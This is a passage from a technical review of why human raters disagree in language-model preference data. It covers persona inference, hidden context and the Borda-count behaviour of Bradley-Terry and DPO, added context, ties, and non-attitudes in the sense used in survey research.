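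Almost any two answers differ somewhat in length or format, so coders would find these causes even in a dataset where every dissenting vote was a mistake. Zhang and colleagues coded only diverging pairs, so their frequencies have no baseline, and a comparison with undisputed pairs would help. If raters usually agree on pairs whose answers differ just as much in length, a difference in length doesn't explain much of the disagreement by itself.

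The 75% also includes cases that have little to do with taste. In about a fifth of the pairs the prompt was underspecified, and raters who wanted the same thing may have guessed differently about what the user meant. Disagreements over complexity may be similar, because the right level depends on who is asking. The samples are also small, so even if the frequencies come from 100 pairs per dataset, the 24% has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

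The coding does support the more modest claim that the answers in most disputed pairs differ in some way that sensible people could care about. This is evidence against treating all disagreement as noise. Standard reward models in effect do this when they score disputed pairs about as decisively as undisputed ones.

### Inferring a user from a rejected answer

Zhang and colleagues classify how two answers differ. Balepur and colleagues try to describe the person who would prefer each answer. They call this persona inference, and it relies on abduction, or reasoning from an outcome to a possible explanation.

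The team generates personas by prompting a language model with five examples they wrote themselves, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen answer, a rejected answer and a persona. They then give it a new pair with the persona left blank and instruct it to describe the user's general characteristics in one short sentence, without specific details from the answers, in the form "The user is [attribute] and prefers [explanation of preference]". To get a persona for the rejected answer, they swap the two answers and run the prompt again, so that the rejected answer is labeled as the chosen one.

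They tested nine models on four datasets: three versions each of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama 3.1. The datasets differ in what makes an answer "better":

- BeaverTails contains requests for advice on sensitive subjects, and raters judged which answer was more helpful or harmless.
- SHP contains questions from the forum site Reddit, where the better answer is the one with more upvotes.
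- Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data contain conversations with an assistant, of which the team used only those with a single exchange.
- Mnemonic contains memory aids for vocabulary, and the better one is the one that helped students learn the word.

The team first excluded many bad answers by keeping only BeaverTails answers marked as safe and SHP answers with at least ten upvotes. They explain that some rejected answers in these two datasets are deliberately harmful or inaccurate, and that the personas for such answers are all unsafe, such as a user who "likes misleading users". They didn't want to train a model to serve such people, which raises the question of whose preferences should count. They then sampled 300 pairs from each dataset, which gave 600 personas per dataset for each model.

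The researchers checked each persona by showing it to GPT-4o with the prompt and both answers, and asking which answer the person described would prefer. They counted the persona as accurate if GPT-4o picked the intended answer. Llama 3.1 405B, the best open model, reached 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its personas for rejected answers were only about six points less accurate than those for chosen ones. Three doctoral students, two of whom co-wrote the paper, repeated 100 of GPT-4o's judgments and agreed with 90% of them. Accuracy was lowest on Mnemonic, probably because it is harder to say why a memory aid works than why an answer is helpful.

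The students also rated 80 personas for BeaverTails. They counted a persona as plausible if such a user is likely to exist. They found the personas for rejected answers about as plausible as the others, but thought those personas applied to slightly fewer people. All three students agreed on plausibility in 95% of cases. They agreed much less about how many people a persona describes, with an alpha of 0.40.

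The personas also show roughly how chosen and rejected answers differ in a dataset. In BeaverTails, words like "meticulous" and "multiple" are typical of personas for chosen answers, and words like "concise" and "to-the-point" are typical of personas for rejected ones. In Mnemonic, students seem to prefer step-by-step breakdowns to romantic or story-like aids. This fits with Zhang and colleagues' finding that length is a common cause of disagreement. But the personas may only restate a difference between the texts. In the BeaverTails training data, chosen answers average 104 tokens (words or parts of words) and rejected ones average 80, so a model could describe the two kinds of user quite well based only on which answer is longer.

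### Training a model on the inferred users

In a second step, called persona tailoring, Balepur and colleagues use the personas as training data. Llama 405B wrote personas for 2,449 training pairs from BeaverTails, 1,059 from Anthropic's data and 328 from Mnemonic. The team then tried three ways to make Llama 8B answer a prompt in a way that suits a given persona: putting five examples in the prompt, training the model to imitate the chosen answers, and following this imitation stage with DPO. The DPO loss is unchanged, except that the input $x$ now contains the persona as well as the prompt.

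The main version trains only on chosen answers and their personas, so the model never learns to produce a rejected answer. The team then used the personas for rejected answers to test whether the model can also serve people with less common needs. For comparison, they gave the same personas to a model trained with ordinary DPO, without personas.

A persona based on a test pair can reveal what the two answers contain. For example, one persona for a question about hacking someone's identity describes a user who wants advice on self-protection instead of being told what not to do. The team therefore ran a second version of the test, in which the persona came from the most similar prompt in the training data.

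The judge was Prometheus, a language model trained to compare answers. It decided which model's answer fitted the persona better and which was of higher quality in general. If the tailored model wins a share $p$ of the comparisons on fit and a share $q$ of those on quality, ignoring ties, the combined gain is

$$\Delta PQ = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{p-0.5}{0.5} + \frac{q-0.5}{0.5}\right) = p + q - 1$$

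This combined gain is 0 for two equally good models and 1 for a model that always wins on both fit and quality. The paper multiplies it by 100 and reports it in points. On average across all the tests, the tailored model won 45.8% of the comparisons on fit and lost 26.7%, so $p$ is 0.63. On quality it won 39.3% and lost 31.5%, so $q$ is 0.56, and the combined gain is about 19 points.

| Dataset | Source of persona | Gain on personas for chosen answers | Gain on personas for rejected answers |
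|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | similar training prompt | 21.3 | 17.9 |
| BeaverTails | test pair itself | 12.5 | 21.3 |
| Anthropic | similar training prompt | 3.3 | 35.6 |
| Anthropic | test pair itself | 9.4 | 28.6 |
| Mnemonic | similar training prompt | 20.7 | 13.3 |

Balepur and colleagues report mean gains of 13.4 on personas for chosen answers and 23.7 on personas for rejected ones, although the five figures in the last column average 23.3. They conclude that ordinary DPO sometimes adapts to common needs but rarely to uncommon ones. The Anthropic data seem to support this, since the difference there is large. But on BeaverTails the two kinds of persona give similar results, and on Mnemonic the gain is larger for the common needs.

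Another problem with the Anthropic results is that the models got stuck repeating themselves in around 20% of cases. When the team removed these cases, the gains on personas for rejected answers fell to 14.4 and 20.2 points. On personas for chosen answers, the tailored model now did worse than ordinary DPO, by 10.4 and 11.9 points. Tailoring still worked better for uncommon needs than for common ones, but its overall advantage was smaller.

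Prometheus is also a fairly rough judge. Its judgments of fit matched those of two authors on 62% of comparisons, where chance would give 33%. The team therefore ran a small study in which eight students wrote 144 personas for twelve questions, then rated both models' answers to the personas they had written. On questions from BeaverTails, the students found the tailored model's answers significantly more personal and about equally good at answering the question. On questions from Anthropic's data, the improvement was minor. The study suggests that a model trained on invented personas can respond to needs that real people describe. But nobody compared the students' personas with rejected answers, so the study doesn't show why raters had rejected those answers.

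Training directly on the rejected answers mostly failed when the team used DPO. They gave the model a persona for the rejected answer and treated that answer as the preferred one, which follows from taking "this answer suits a different user" literally. On Mnemonic, the resulting model scored 20 to 25 points below an ordinary DPO model without personas, whereas training on chosen answers had produced gains of 26 to 29 points. On Anthropic's data, training on rejected answers lost 5 to 8 points.

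The other two methods did better with rejected answers. Imitating them gave gains on Mnemonic and on Anthropic's data. Putting five rejected memory aids and their personas in the prompt gave a 70-point gain on Mnemonic, compared with 20 points for chosen ones. Rejected answers evidently contain something useful, at least for that dataset.

Balepur and colleagues explain the DPO result by noting that a person may have a good reason to prefer the rejected answer even though another answer would suit her better. Someone who likes brevity might prefer the shorter answer about necklaces, but she might like a short answer that also recommends a metal even more. If the rejected answer is also vague or partly wrong, DPO may teach the model to be vague or wrong for everyone who asks for brevity. This weakens the view somewhat, because a rejected answer may have a quality that suits a different user,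 such as being short, even if the answer as a whole suits nobody very well.

### A persona for every label

Persona inference generates a persona for each answer from the prompt and the two answers, without any information about the rater. If a rater meant to choose answer A but clicked on B, the method would produce the same two personas, with only the labels "chosen" and "rejected" swapped. A plausible persona for B therefore doesn't show that the rater had the need it describes.

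The published results show roughly what reversing the labels would do. The team generated every persona for a rejected answer by telling the model that the user had chosen that answer, and for Llama 405B this lowered accuracy by only 6 points. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, the difference in accuracy between personas for chosen and rejected answers would shrink to $(1 - 2 \times 0.2) \times 6$, or 3.6 points, which is too small to identify which individual pairs were mislabeled.

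Balepur and colleagues take the small difference as a sign that people may prefer rejected answers for valid reasons. It could equally mean that a capable model can produce a reason to like almost any text. Telling these explanations apart would require pairs where one answer has no legitimate appeal, but the team had tried to filter those out.

One of the paper's examples suggests that the filter missed some. A user asks where to find legal advice about injury prevention, and the rejected answer recommends the CDC's website, claiming that it provides comprehensive legal advice. The CDC is the US public health agency, so this is poor advice, and the rater may well have rejected it for that reason. But the inferred persona explains the rejection as a matter of taste, describing a direct user who prefers "concise and specific information sources".

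Other examples are more convincing. When a user says they want to buy a Bluetooth speaker, the rejected answer asks what kind they are looking for. The persona describes someone who likes direct questions that quickly narrow down what they need, as many people would. Both personas follow the same pattern, though, and only someone who knows what the CDC does can tell that one of them makes a mistake look like a preference.

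*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes the general point that a plausible reason for a choice may not be what caused it. It accepts that a model's reasons can suggest hypotheses or help people label data. But a model that explains someone's choice in sensible psychological language may produce a rationale without identifying what caused the choice.

There is some experimental evidence that models fit their reasons to whatever label they see. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested five fairly small language models, which judged answers alongside labels that were sometimes reversed or replaced with placebos. In cases where a model's verdict stayed the same, the share of its explanation that leaned towards the label was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B and between 0.25 and 0.35 for Llama 8B, but at most about 0.10 for the other three models. For the susceptible models,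 placebo labels had about as much effect as the others. When ordinarily prompted models judged under reversed labels and were then shown the true ones, they changed their judgment in 76% to 85% of cases. Persona inference pushes a model even further towards the label, because the instructions tell it to explain the user's choice.

Asking people whether a persona is plausible may not be a strong check either. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people and language models rated possible answers to commonsense questions before and after reading a model's arguments. Ratings tended to rise after arguments for an answer and fall after arguments against it. Even the wrong answers, which started with low ratings, dropped further on average. A persona is in effect a short argument for an answer, so reading it may make the answer seem more reasonable.

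A further test by Balepur and colleagues has the same problem. They asked language models which of two answers they preferred, then asked again after showing them personas for both answers. Models that first preferred the chosen answer switched 36% of the time, and those that first preferred the rejected answer switched 49% of the time. The team treats this as confirming that the needs behind rejected answers are valid. The result shows that these personas can change a model's preference, but a well-written excuse for a wrong label might do that too.

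Persona tailoring doesn't require the personas to describe the actual raters. Balepur and colleagues want a model that can adapt to a user who states her needs, and an invented user who likes short answers may be as useful for training it as a real one. The objection is to using the personas as evidence of what a rejection meant. Because training may work as well with invented users, the trained model's success is weak evidence about whether disputed pairs come from differences between people.

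### Checking personas against something else

A better version of the reversed-label test would use pairs where the right answer is clear. Researchers could take the 10 AM request, mark the 2 PM reply as chosen, and ask the model for a persona. The instructions would have to let the model respond that no reasonable user would choose this reply, an option that Balepur and colleagues' instructions don't include. If the model still described a user who is flexible about time, its personas for disputed pairs would deserve little trust. If it usually declined to give one for such clear pairs, a persona for a disputed pair would be at least some evidence that the answer had a legitimate appeal.

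Datasets with several raters per pair allow another test. If personas reflect real needs, the personas for the losing answer should apply to more people on pairs that split the raters evenly than on pairs where everyone agreed. MultiPref includes individual judgments, so this would be fairly easy to check. The test would not show what any particular rater wanted.

Researchers could also ask raters for their reasons, or use the written ones in HelpSteer3-Preference, and check whether an inferred persona matches the rater's explanation for that pair better than explanations for other pairs. Balepur and colleagues recommend collecting reasons directly in specialised fields, where models have more trouble inferring them. Xu and colleagues caution that raters' explanations help put a disagreement in context but don't fully separate error from real variation. A rater who clicked carelessly may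 still think of a reason afterwards.

The most informative test is probably to predict the same rater's other choices. A single choice is weak evidence about a person, even if the persona fits it perfectly. Suppose a quarter of raters like short answers and pick the shorter one 90% of the time, while the rest pick it 20% of the time, through carelessness or for reasons specific to the pair. Among raters who pick the short answer about necklaces, the share who generally like short answers is

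$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.9}{0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.225}{0.375} = 0.6$$

A persona that describes the rater as preferring short answers would be wrong for 40% of these raters, even though it explains all of their choices equally well. If a rater also picks the shorter answer on a second, unrelated pair, the probability that she prefers short answers rises to 87%, and after a third such choice it is 97%.

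*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) describes a method for building user profiles from people's online activity. A user who scrolls past a post has in a sense rejected it, perhaps out of dislike, but perhaps because they were busy or distracted. The method therefore never adds anything to a profile based on a single skipped post alone. It generates up to three possible preferences for each skipped post, deliberately allowing too many, then checks them against the rest of the user's history and keeps only those with enough confidence and supporting evidence. If a user skips many similar posts within a short time, the method may record a dislike. Applied to preference data, the same rule would treat a persona based on one rejected answer as a guess that needs confirming.

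In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) try to separate a person's stable traits from the circumstances of a particular choice. Their method turns each choice into a list of numbers, then replaces that list with the closest entry in a codebook shared by all users. Someone who wants brief advice about work and someone who wants brief shopping tips might get the same entry, which represents a general preference for efficiency. The method then combines a person's entries with a new question to predict which of two answers that person will prefer.

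This at least tests the inferred persona on choices that didn't produce it. The data include PRISM, a collection of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues report that their method predicts better than baselines including Balepur and colleagues' persona inference and a Bradley-Terry model that treats everyone alike, with notable gains on hard cases where the situation changes. Better average predictions are some evidence that the method captures real differences between people, but many of the individual rejections it learned from could still be slips.

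Another control would be to swap personas between raters. If a persona inferred from one rater's choice predicts her other choices no better than a persona inferred from someone else's choice, it describes a common taste or nothing at all, rather than her own taste. MultiPref would suit this test because its raters judged about 225 pairs each on average, but HelpSteer2 wouldn't because it doesn't identify its raters.

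## The view that the comparison left something out

On this view, raters disagree because the question they had to answer was incomplete. The necklace prompt leaves out who the gift is for and how much the buyer already knows, so each rater has to assume these details. The long answer with its list of factors looks more useful if she imagines someone who has never bought jewellery, and the short one looks more useful if she imagines someone standing in a shop. The same rater could pick either answer, so her rejection of the other is weak evidence about her tastes or how carefully she rated.

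If everybody knew the facts, raters who had only guessed differently would mostly agree, whereas raters who want different things, as the previous view supposes, would still disagree. In some cases nothing is missing, and raters disagree only because both answers are good enough and the task makes them choose. Developers who accept this view would add context to unclear prompts and let raters mark acceptable answers as tied.

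### Facts that never reach the reward model

The term "hidden context" comes from Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use it for any information that affects a rater's judgment but isn't part of the reward model's input, and they list four sources:

- The rater knows something that the model doesn't, such as the date.
- The developer pools judgments made under different instructions, as in Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness.
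- The raters want different things, and the data don't identify them.
- The rater makes random slips, which can be represented as a hidden number added to the value of each answer.

This definition also covers rater error and lasting differences between people, so the mathematics below holds whichever of these explains the disagreement. Finding hidden context of this broad kind in a dataset doesn't show that the prompts were incomplete.

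Let $u(a,z)$ be the value of answer $a$ when the hidden facts are $z$. Ignoring exact ties in value, the share of votes that $a$ receives against $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Pr_z\left[\,u(a,z) > u(b,z)\,\right]$$

A 75% majority may therefore just mean that $a$ is better under the facts that hold three quarters of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college in the US. Its developer asks users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of the users come from richer families, most votes will go to answers that leave the grant out, and the model will learn to stop mentioning it. Suppose that leaving it out is worth 1 point to each richer student and mentioning it is worth 20 points to each poorer one. Mentioning the grant is then worth an average of 4 points per user, compared with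 0.8 for leaving it out, but it loses the vote four to one. A model that knew each student's income could give both groups the better answer for them.

### Why pooled votes rank answers by Borda count

When a developer pools comparisons that depend on different hidden facts, the fitted Bradley-Terry scores rank the answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer. This ranking can differ from what most people prefer. Suppose 60% of users rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B ranks first because its average chance of beating another answer is 70%, compared with 60% for A, even though most users prefer A to B.

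| | Share preferring it to A | to B | to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| Answer B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| Answer C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

B ranks first because it beats C every time, although most users prefer A to B. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores are $r_A \approx 0$, $r_B \approx 0.31$ and $r_C \approx -1.24$. With these scores, the model predicts that 58% of people prefer B to A, but only 40% do.

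The reason is that training settles on scores at which each answer's predicted wins match its actual wins, summed over all the other answers:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Adding one half to both sides, as if each answer also tied with itself, turns the left side into a sum over all the answers. That sum is the same increasing function of $r_a$ for every answer $a$, so an answer with more wins must have a higher score.

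Ranking B first may not be a mistake. Nobody ranks B last, whereas 40% rank A last and may dislike it a lot. The right choice depends on how much each group would lose, and comparisons don't record that. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such data, however many comparisons it has. However, they also prove that the ranking is correct if the hidden facts affect every answer like random noise of the same kind. Careless slips might roughly meet this condition, but the Pell Grant example doesn't, because income matters much more for one answer than for the other.

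DPO has the same property. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that, with enough data, DPO most raises the probability of the answers with the highest Borda count. The paper also notes that this ranking depends on which other answers are in the dataset. In the example above, if A and B are equally common, A ranks first when C makes up less than a fifth of the sampled answers, and B ranks first when C makes up more than a fifth. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't change this.

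Another of their examples has three equally large groups of users. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries have the highest average value, but DPO favours the medium length, which no group strongly wants. If the prompts mentioned the length each user wanted, the model could learn to provide it instead of a compromise.

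### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method, distributional preference learning, that doesn't require the missing facts. The reward model gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In the simpler version this range is a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and the probability of a vote for A over B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

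where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is one point higher and both standard deviations are 1, A should win 76% of the votes. If both are 2, it should win only 64%. An even split on one pair can't show how wide the ranges are, but comparisons with other answers can. An answer that only narrowly beats poor answers, and only narrowly loses to excellent ones, probably has a wide range.

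To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, the team calculates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers' means:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the means}}{\text{variance of the means} + \text{average of } s^2}$$

An $r^2$ of 1 would mean that the text of the answers explains all of the variation in scores. The team tested the measure on Anthropic's data, where they knew one missing fact, which was whether the rater had judged helpfulness or harmlessness. $r^2$ was 0.89 for the helpfulness judgments, 0.77 for harmlessness and 0.53 for the two combined. A second version of the method, which doesn't assume a bell curve, gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions gave the lowest value for the combined data, which indicates that something is missing from it. But the values differ so much between versions that a single $r^2$ means little without another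 to compare it with.

The ranges can also help with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, often by exploiting its training to be helpful. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of these prompts. The second version of the new method did so on 32% when the team compared the means, but on 13% when they scored each answer near the bottom of its range, which penalises answers that might be very bad. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model.

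A wide range doesn't show why people's judgments varied. An answer may have one because its value depends on the user's income, or because half the raters skimmed it. Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend that developers read the answers with wide ranges to see what might have caused the disagreement.

### Adding the missing facts

A more direct test is to supply a plausible context and see whether preferences change. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset in which every preference reverses when the context changes. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer covers nutrition and history, and the other covers the economics of the pizza business. The first is better if the user is writing for a nutrition class, and the second is better if the user is entering a business competition.

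The dataset has about 11,000 such pairs, all written by GPT-4 Turbo. Each pair comes with two short criteria, one favouring each answer, and two longer scenarios that imply the criteria. Because each answer in a pair is the intended one half the time, a judge that doesn't see the context can do no better than 50%. The table shows how often three models picked the intended answer.

| | No context | Short criterion | Longer scenario |
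|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct 70B | 52% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90% | 75% |
| Small model trained on this dataset | 51% | 99% | 96% |

The team also judged 100 examples of each kind without seeing the intended answers, and their choices matched those answers 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios. So people can reverse their preference between two decent answers when the user's purpose changes, as this view requires. But the team designed the pairs to produce this reversal, so the experiment can't show how many real disputes arise this way. The drop from criteria to scenarios also suggests that untrained models have more trouble with the kind of background a real user might mention than with an explicit standard.

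Reward models may ignore context. Pitis and colleagues told several models that they were playing a game in which answers should be nonsense and ratings random. A model that followed this instruction would match the usual human preferences half the time. UltraRM, a widely used reward model, still matched them 72% of the time on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors ask a question and compare two models' answers. Adding facts to a prompt therefore won't help much unless the developer also trains the reward model to use them.

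In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of added context with a larger group of human raters. One of their examples is the question "Is coffee good for you?", where a sensible answer depends on whether the person has high blood pressure. They selected 1,881 prompts that three language models all labeled as needing more context. The models wrote about nine follow-up questions per prompt, each with several possible answers. GPT-4o then picked one answer to each follow-up question, so that the answers for each prompt described a consistent user.

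The raters compared answers from pairs of models and could call a tie. Some saw only the original question. Others also saw the added context, either with answers written without it or with answers written for that user. Three raters judged each combination of 100 questions, three model pairs and three conditions, for a total of 2,700 human judgments.

Context raised agreement by roughly 3 to 5 percentage points among people and by 3 to 10 points among language models acting as judges. In some comparisons it reversed which of two models came out ahead. Judges also justified their choices by surface features, such as style, 5 to 7 points less often.

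If missing facts caused much of the disagreement, context should have raised agreement among people by more than it did. Even if raters had agreed 75% of the time without context, they would still disagree about 20% of the time with it. The experiment may understate the effect, because two answers written without the context may both ignore it. If neither coffee answer mentions blood pressure, knowing about the user's blood pressure problem doesn't help the rater choose. When the models did see the context, their answers changed too, so any gain in agreement may come partly from clearer differences between the answers.

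### When both answers are acceptable

When raters must choose between two answers, a split vote doesn't mean that anyone objected to either, since they may all have found both acceptable. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 people in Malaysia to rate answers separately instead of picking a winner. The prompts covered subjects on which Malaysians often differ, such as religion, language and regional identity. The paper's example is the year of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also includes Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so either year can be a reasonable answer.

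The study, from June 2026, has 107 prompts, each with three answers from different language models. Three raters judged every answer to a prompt as acceptable or not, and could accept all three or none. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two answers were acceptable to at least two of the three raters. Individual raters accepted more than one answer 70% of the time. On 44 prompts, no single answer had the most support, so a method that keeps one winner would have to break a tie.

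The 79% depends heavily on counting an answer as acceptable when only two of the three raters accept it. If all three must accept it, only 23 prompts, or 21.5%, have more than one acceptable answer. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they rated, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, regardless of content, an answer would have reached two acceptances 72% of the time, and 80% of prompts would have had at least two such answers, which is about the same as the observed 79%.

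Chua and colleagues checked for this by comparing how many answers each participant accepted with how well their judgments matched the majority, and found no significant link. With only 20 participants, the check could easily have missed one. It also isn't very strict, because an accepted answer needs only one other rater's acceptance to have a majority. The written reasons are better evidence that people were paying attention. In one case, two raters accepted an answer about speaking Malay in a private company because it explained the tension between national identity and business practice, although all three supported a more practical answer.

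Participants were probably also more tolerant because they had been told that there was no single correct answer and that disagreement was expected. More importantly, a person can find two answers acceptable and still clearly prefer one. The study shows that raters who are free to accept several answers often do, at least on sensitive subjects, but they might still have had a preference in an ordinary comparison, which they weren't asked to make.

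*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) did ask for preferences while allowing ties, though on a small scale. Two researchers ranked proposals for AI research, rather than chat answers, on five qualities, including novelty and clarity. Their rankings produced 150 comparisons across ten topics. The researchers gave the same verdict in 44% of these comparisons. In 46%, one called a tie and the other preferred a proposal, and in the remaining 10% they preferred opposite proposals.

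If the two had been forced to choose and had broken ties by tossing a coin, they would have agreed at most 67% of the time on average (the 44% plus half of the 46%). A dataset that recorded only their choices would show disagreement on at least 33% of comparisons, although they held opposite preferences on 10%.

Much of this pattern comes from one person, who called ties in between 30% and 83% of comparisons, depending on the quality being judged. On clarity, the two gave the same verdict only 20% of the time but never contradicted each other. Frequent ties leave few chances for contradiction, which partly explains the 90% figure. When both took a side, they preferred opposite proposals at least 19% of the time.

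Allowing ties doesn't remove all the disagreement in chat data either. MultiPref's raters could call a tie, yet on 11% of pairs some raters still clearly preferred opposite responses, and a forced choice can't explain those disagreements.

### Context that decides the answer

People who doubt this view reply that context can create agreement as well as reveal it. Suppose a researcher adds to the necklace prompt that the buyer is in a hurry and wants one sentence of advice. Nearly everyone will pick the short answer. If the researcher instead adds that the buyer wants to know everything that might matter, nearly everyone will pick the long one. Either addition would end the dispute, but neither shows what the original four raters had in mind.

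A theoretical result from Pitis and colleagues makes the problem more precise. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true difference in value between two answers in the user's actual context $c$, let $\hat\Delta$ be the model's estimate of such a difference, and let $\hat c$ be the context the model has guessed. Then

$$\left|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right| \;\le\; \left|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c\right| + \left|\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}\right|$$

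The first term on the right is the error the model would make even if it knew the context, and the second is the error from guessing the context wrongly. A more specific context makes the first term smaller but is usually harder to guess. In the extreme case, the context is "The preferred response is" followed by one of the answers. Anyone who reads it knows which answer is preferred, but guessing that context is exactly as hard as guessing the preference.

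Their results on 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena show how much this can matter. GPT-4 wrote two contexts for each vote, one based only on the prompt and the two answers, and one written after it also saw which answer the person had chosen. The table shows how often two models then predicted the vote correctly.

| | No context | Context written without the vote | Context written after seeing the vote |
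|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 77.1% | 85.8% |
| Small model trained on context | 77.2% | 78.1% | 90.9% |

For the small model, a context guessed without knowing the vote added about one point, and a context written with knowledge of the vote added almost 13 more. Some of that extra gain may reflect real facts about the users that the vote helped to uncover. But a context written to fit a known choice has the same weakness as a persona written to fit a label, because GPT-4 could have written an equally fitting one for the opposite vote.

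The human experiment avoids this problem, since Malaviya and colleagues didn't choose contexts to match earlier votes. But the raters who saw context also had a different task, because they had to check whether each answer met each listed requirement before giving an overall preference. Two people who have just filled in the same checklist may agree because they are judging by the same standards, even if the user who asked the question would have cared about something else. The team describes context as a way to "nudge" evaluators away from surface features.

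Such influence is sometimes appropriate. If the person asking about coffee really has high blood pressure, raters should change their minds, and a developer who has this information should provide it. But these users were invented, and a label collected for an invented user doesn't establish how the model should answer the original question when it knows nothing about the person.

Researchers could separate the effect of the facts from that of the checklist by giving some raters an equally long list of requirements irrelevant to the choice. If agreement rose just as much in that group, the added facts would explain little of the increase. Researchers could also ask raters of disputed pairs which user they picture, ideally before showing them the answers, so that they can't adapt the user to their choice. If raters who pictured the same user mostly picked the same answer, the missing context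 would be a good explanation of the original split.

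## The view that some labels record no settled preference

A rater may know all the relevant facts and still have no settled preference between two answers. On this view, some labels exist only because the task required a choice, and they contain little or no information about what the rater wants.

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a position paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that training on preference data assumes that raters have a preference between the answers, that the task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the truth when raters disagree. Most of the debate about disagreement concerns the last assumption. Ghafouri and colleagues think the other two need to be examined first, because there is little point in asking how to combine people's preferences, or how to fit a model to each person's,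 if some of the responses aren't preferences at all.

People who hold this view expect most raters to have a stable preference when one answer is clearly better. They worry more about judgments of harmfulness, political neutrality or emotional support, where a rater may never have thought about the question before.

### From opinion polls to preference data

The idea comes from survey research. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, analyzed a survey in which the same Americans answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On several issues, their answers in one interview were only weakly related to their answers in the next. He concluded that many of them had no real opinion and answered more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

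Psychologists have a related idea, the constructed preference, which a person forms during the judgment from whatever considerations happen to stand out. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews the evidence, including an experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Participants chose between two bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one:

- The safer bet had an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24.
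- The riskier bet had a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet then put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that naming a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the chances of winning.

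If this carries over to AI answers, which answer is rejected may depend on how a project collects preferences. The same person might reject one answer when she chooses between the two, as in MultiPref, and the other when she scores each separately, as in HelpSteer2. Slovic notes that economists eventually eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Rating projects rarely have similar conditions.

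### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types, each with its own sign and treatment.

| Type | What happens | Sign | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it | Scores for the same item swing widely, and nothing in the content gives a reason to prefer anything | Exclude the response or give it less weight |
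| Constructed preference | The rater forms a judgment from whatever stands out | Scores differ a lot between equivalent items, and several standards could reasonably apply | Ask the question better and interpret the response with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Scores make no sense, such as a high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen the raters |
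| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | Scores stay stable, or change moderately on a subject that involves values | Train on it, and represent differences between people |

To find out which type a response belongs to, a developer has to ask again under conditions that shouldn't change the answer. She can repeat the same item later, reword it, or swap the order of the two answers. She can also compare a rater's responses to different items that involve the same value. For two-way choices, the simplest measure is the share of repeated items on which the rater gives the same response. A share near 50% suggests that the rater is choosing at random. For scores out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest counting two scores as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other.

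These tests don't fully separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences. A rater with no opinion and a rater torn between two standards could both score the same answer 30 one day and 80 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and use the content to decide. They call the response a non-attitude if they can't think of any reason to prefer one thing over another, and a constructed preference if they can think of competing reasons. This decision matters because they would discard non-attitudes and keep constructed preferences.

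### Raters who mean different things by "helpful"

Asking raters the same question again can't detect every problem with a label. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another may take it to mean emotionally supportive, and a third may look for practical steps. Each could answer the same way every time and still disagree with the other two. Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance. They think it calls for a clearer question, not a separate model of each rater's preferences.

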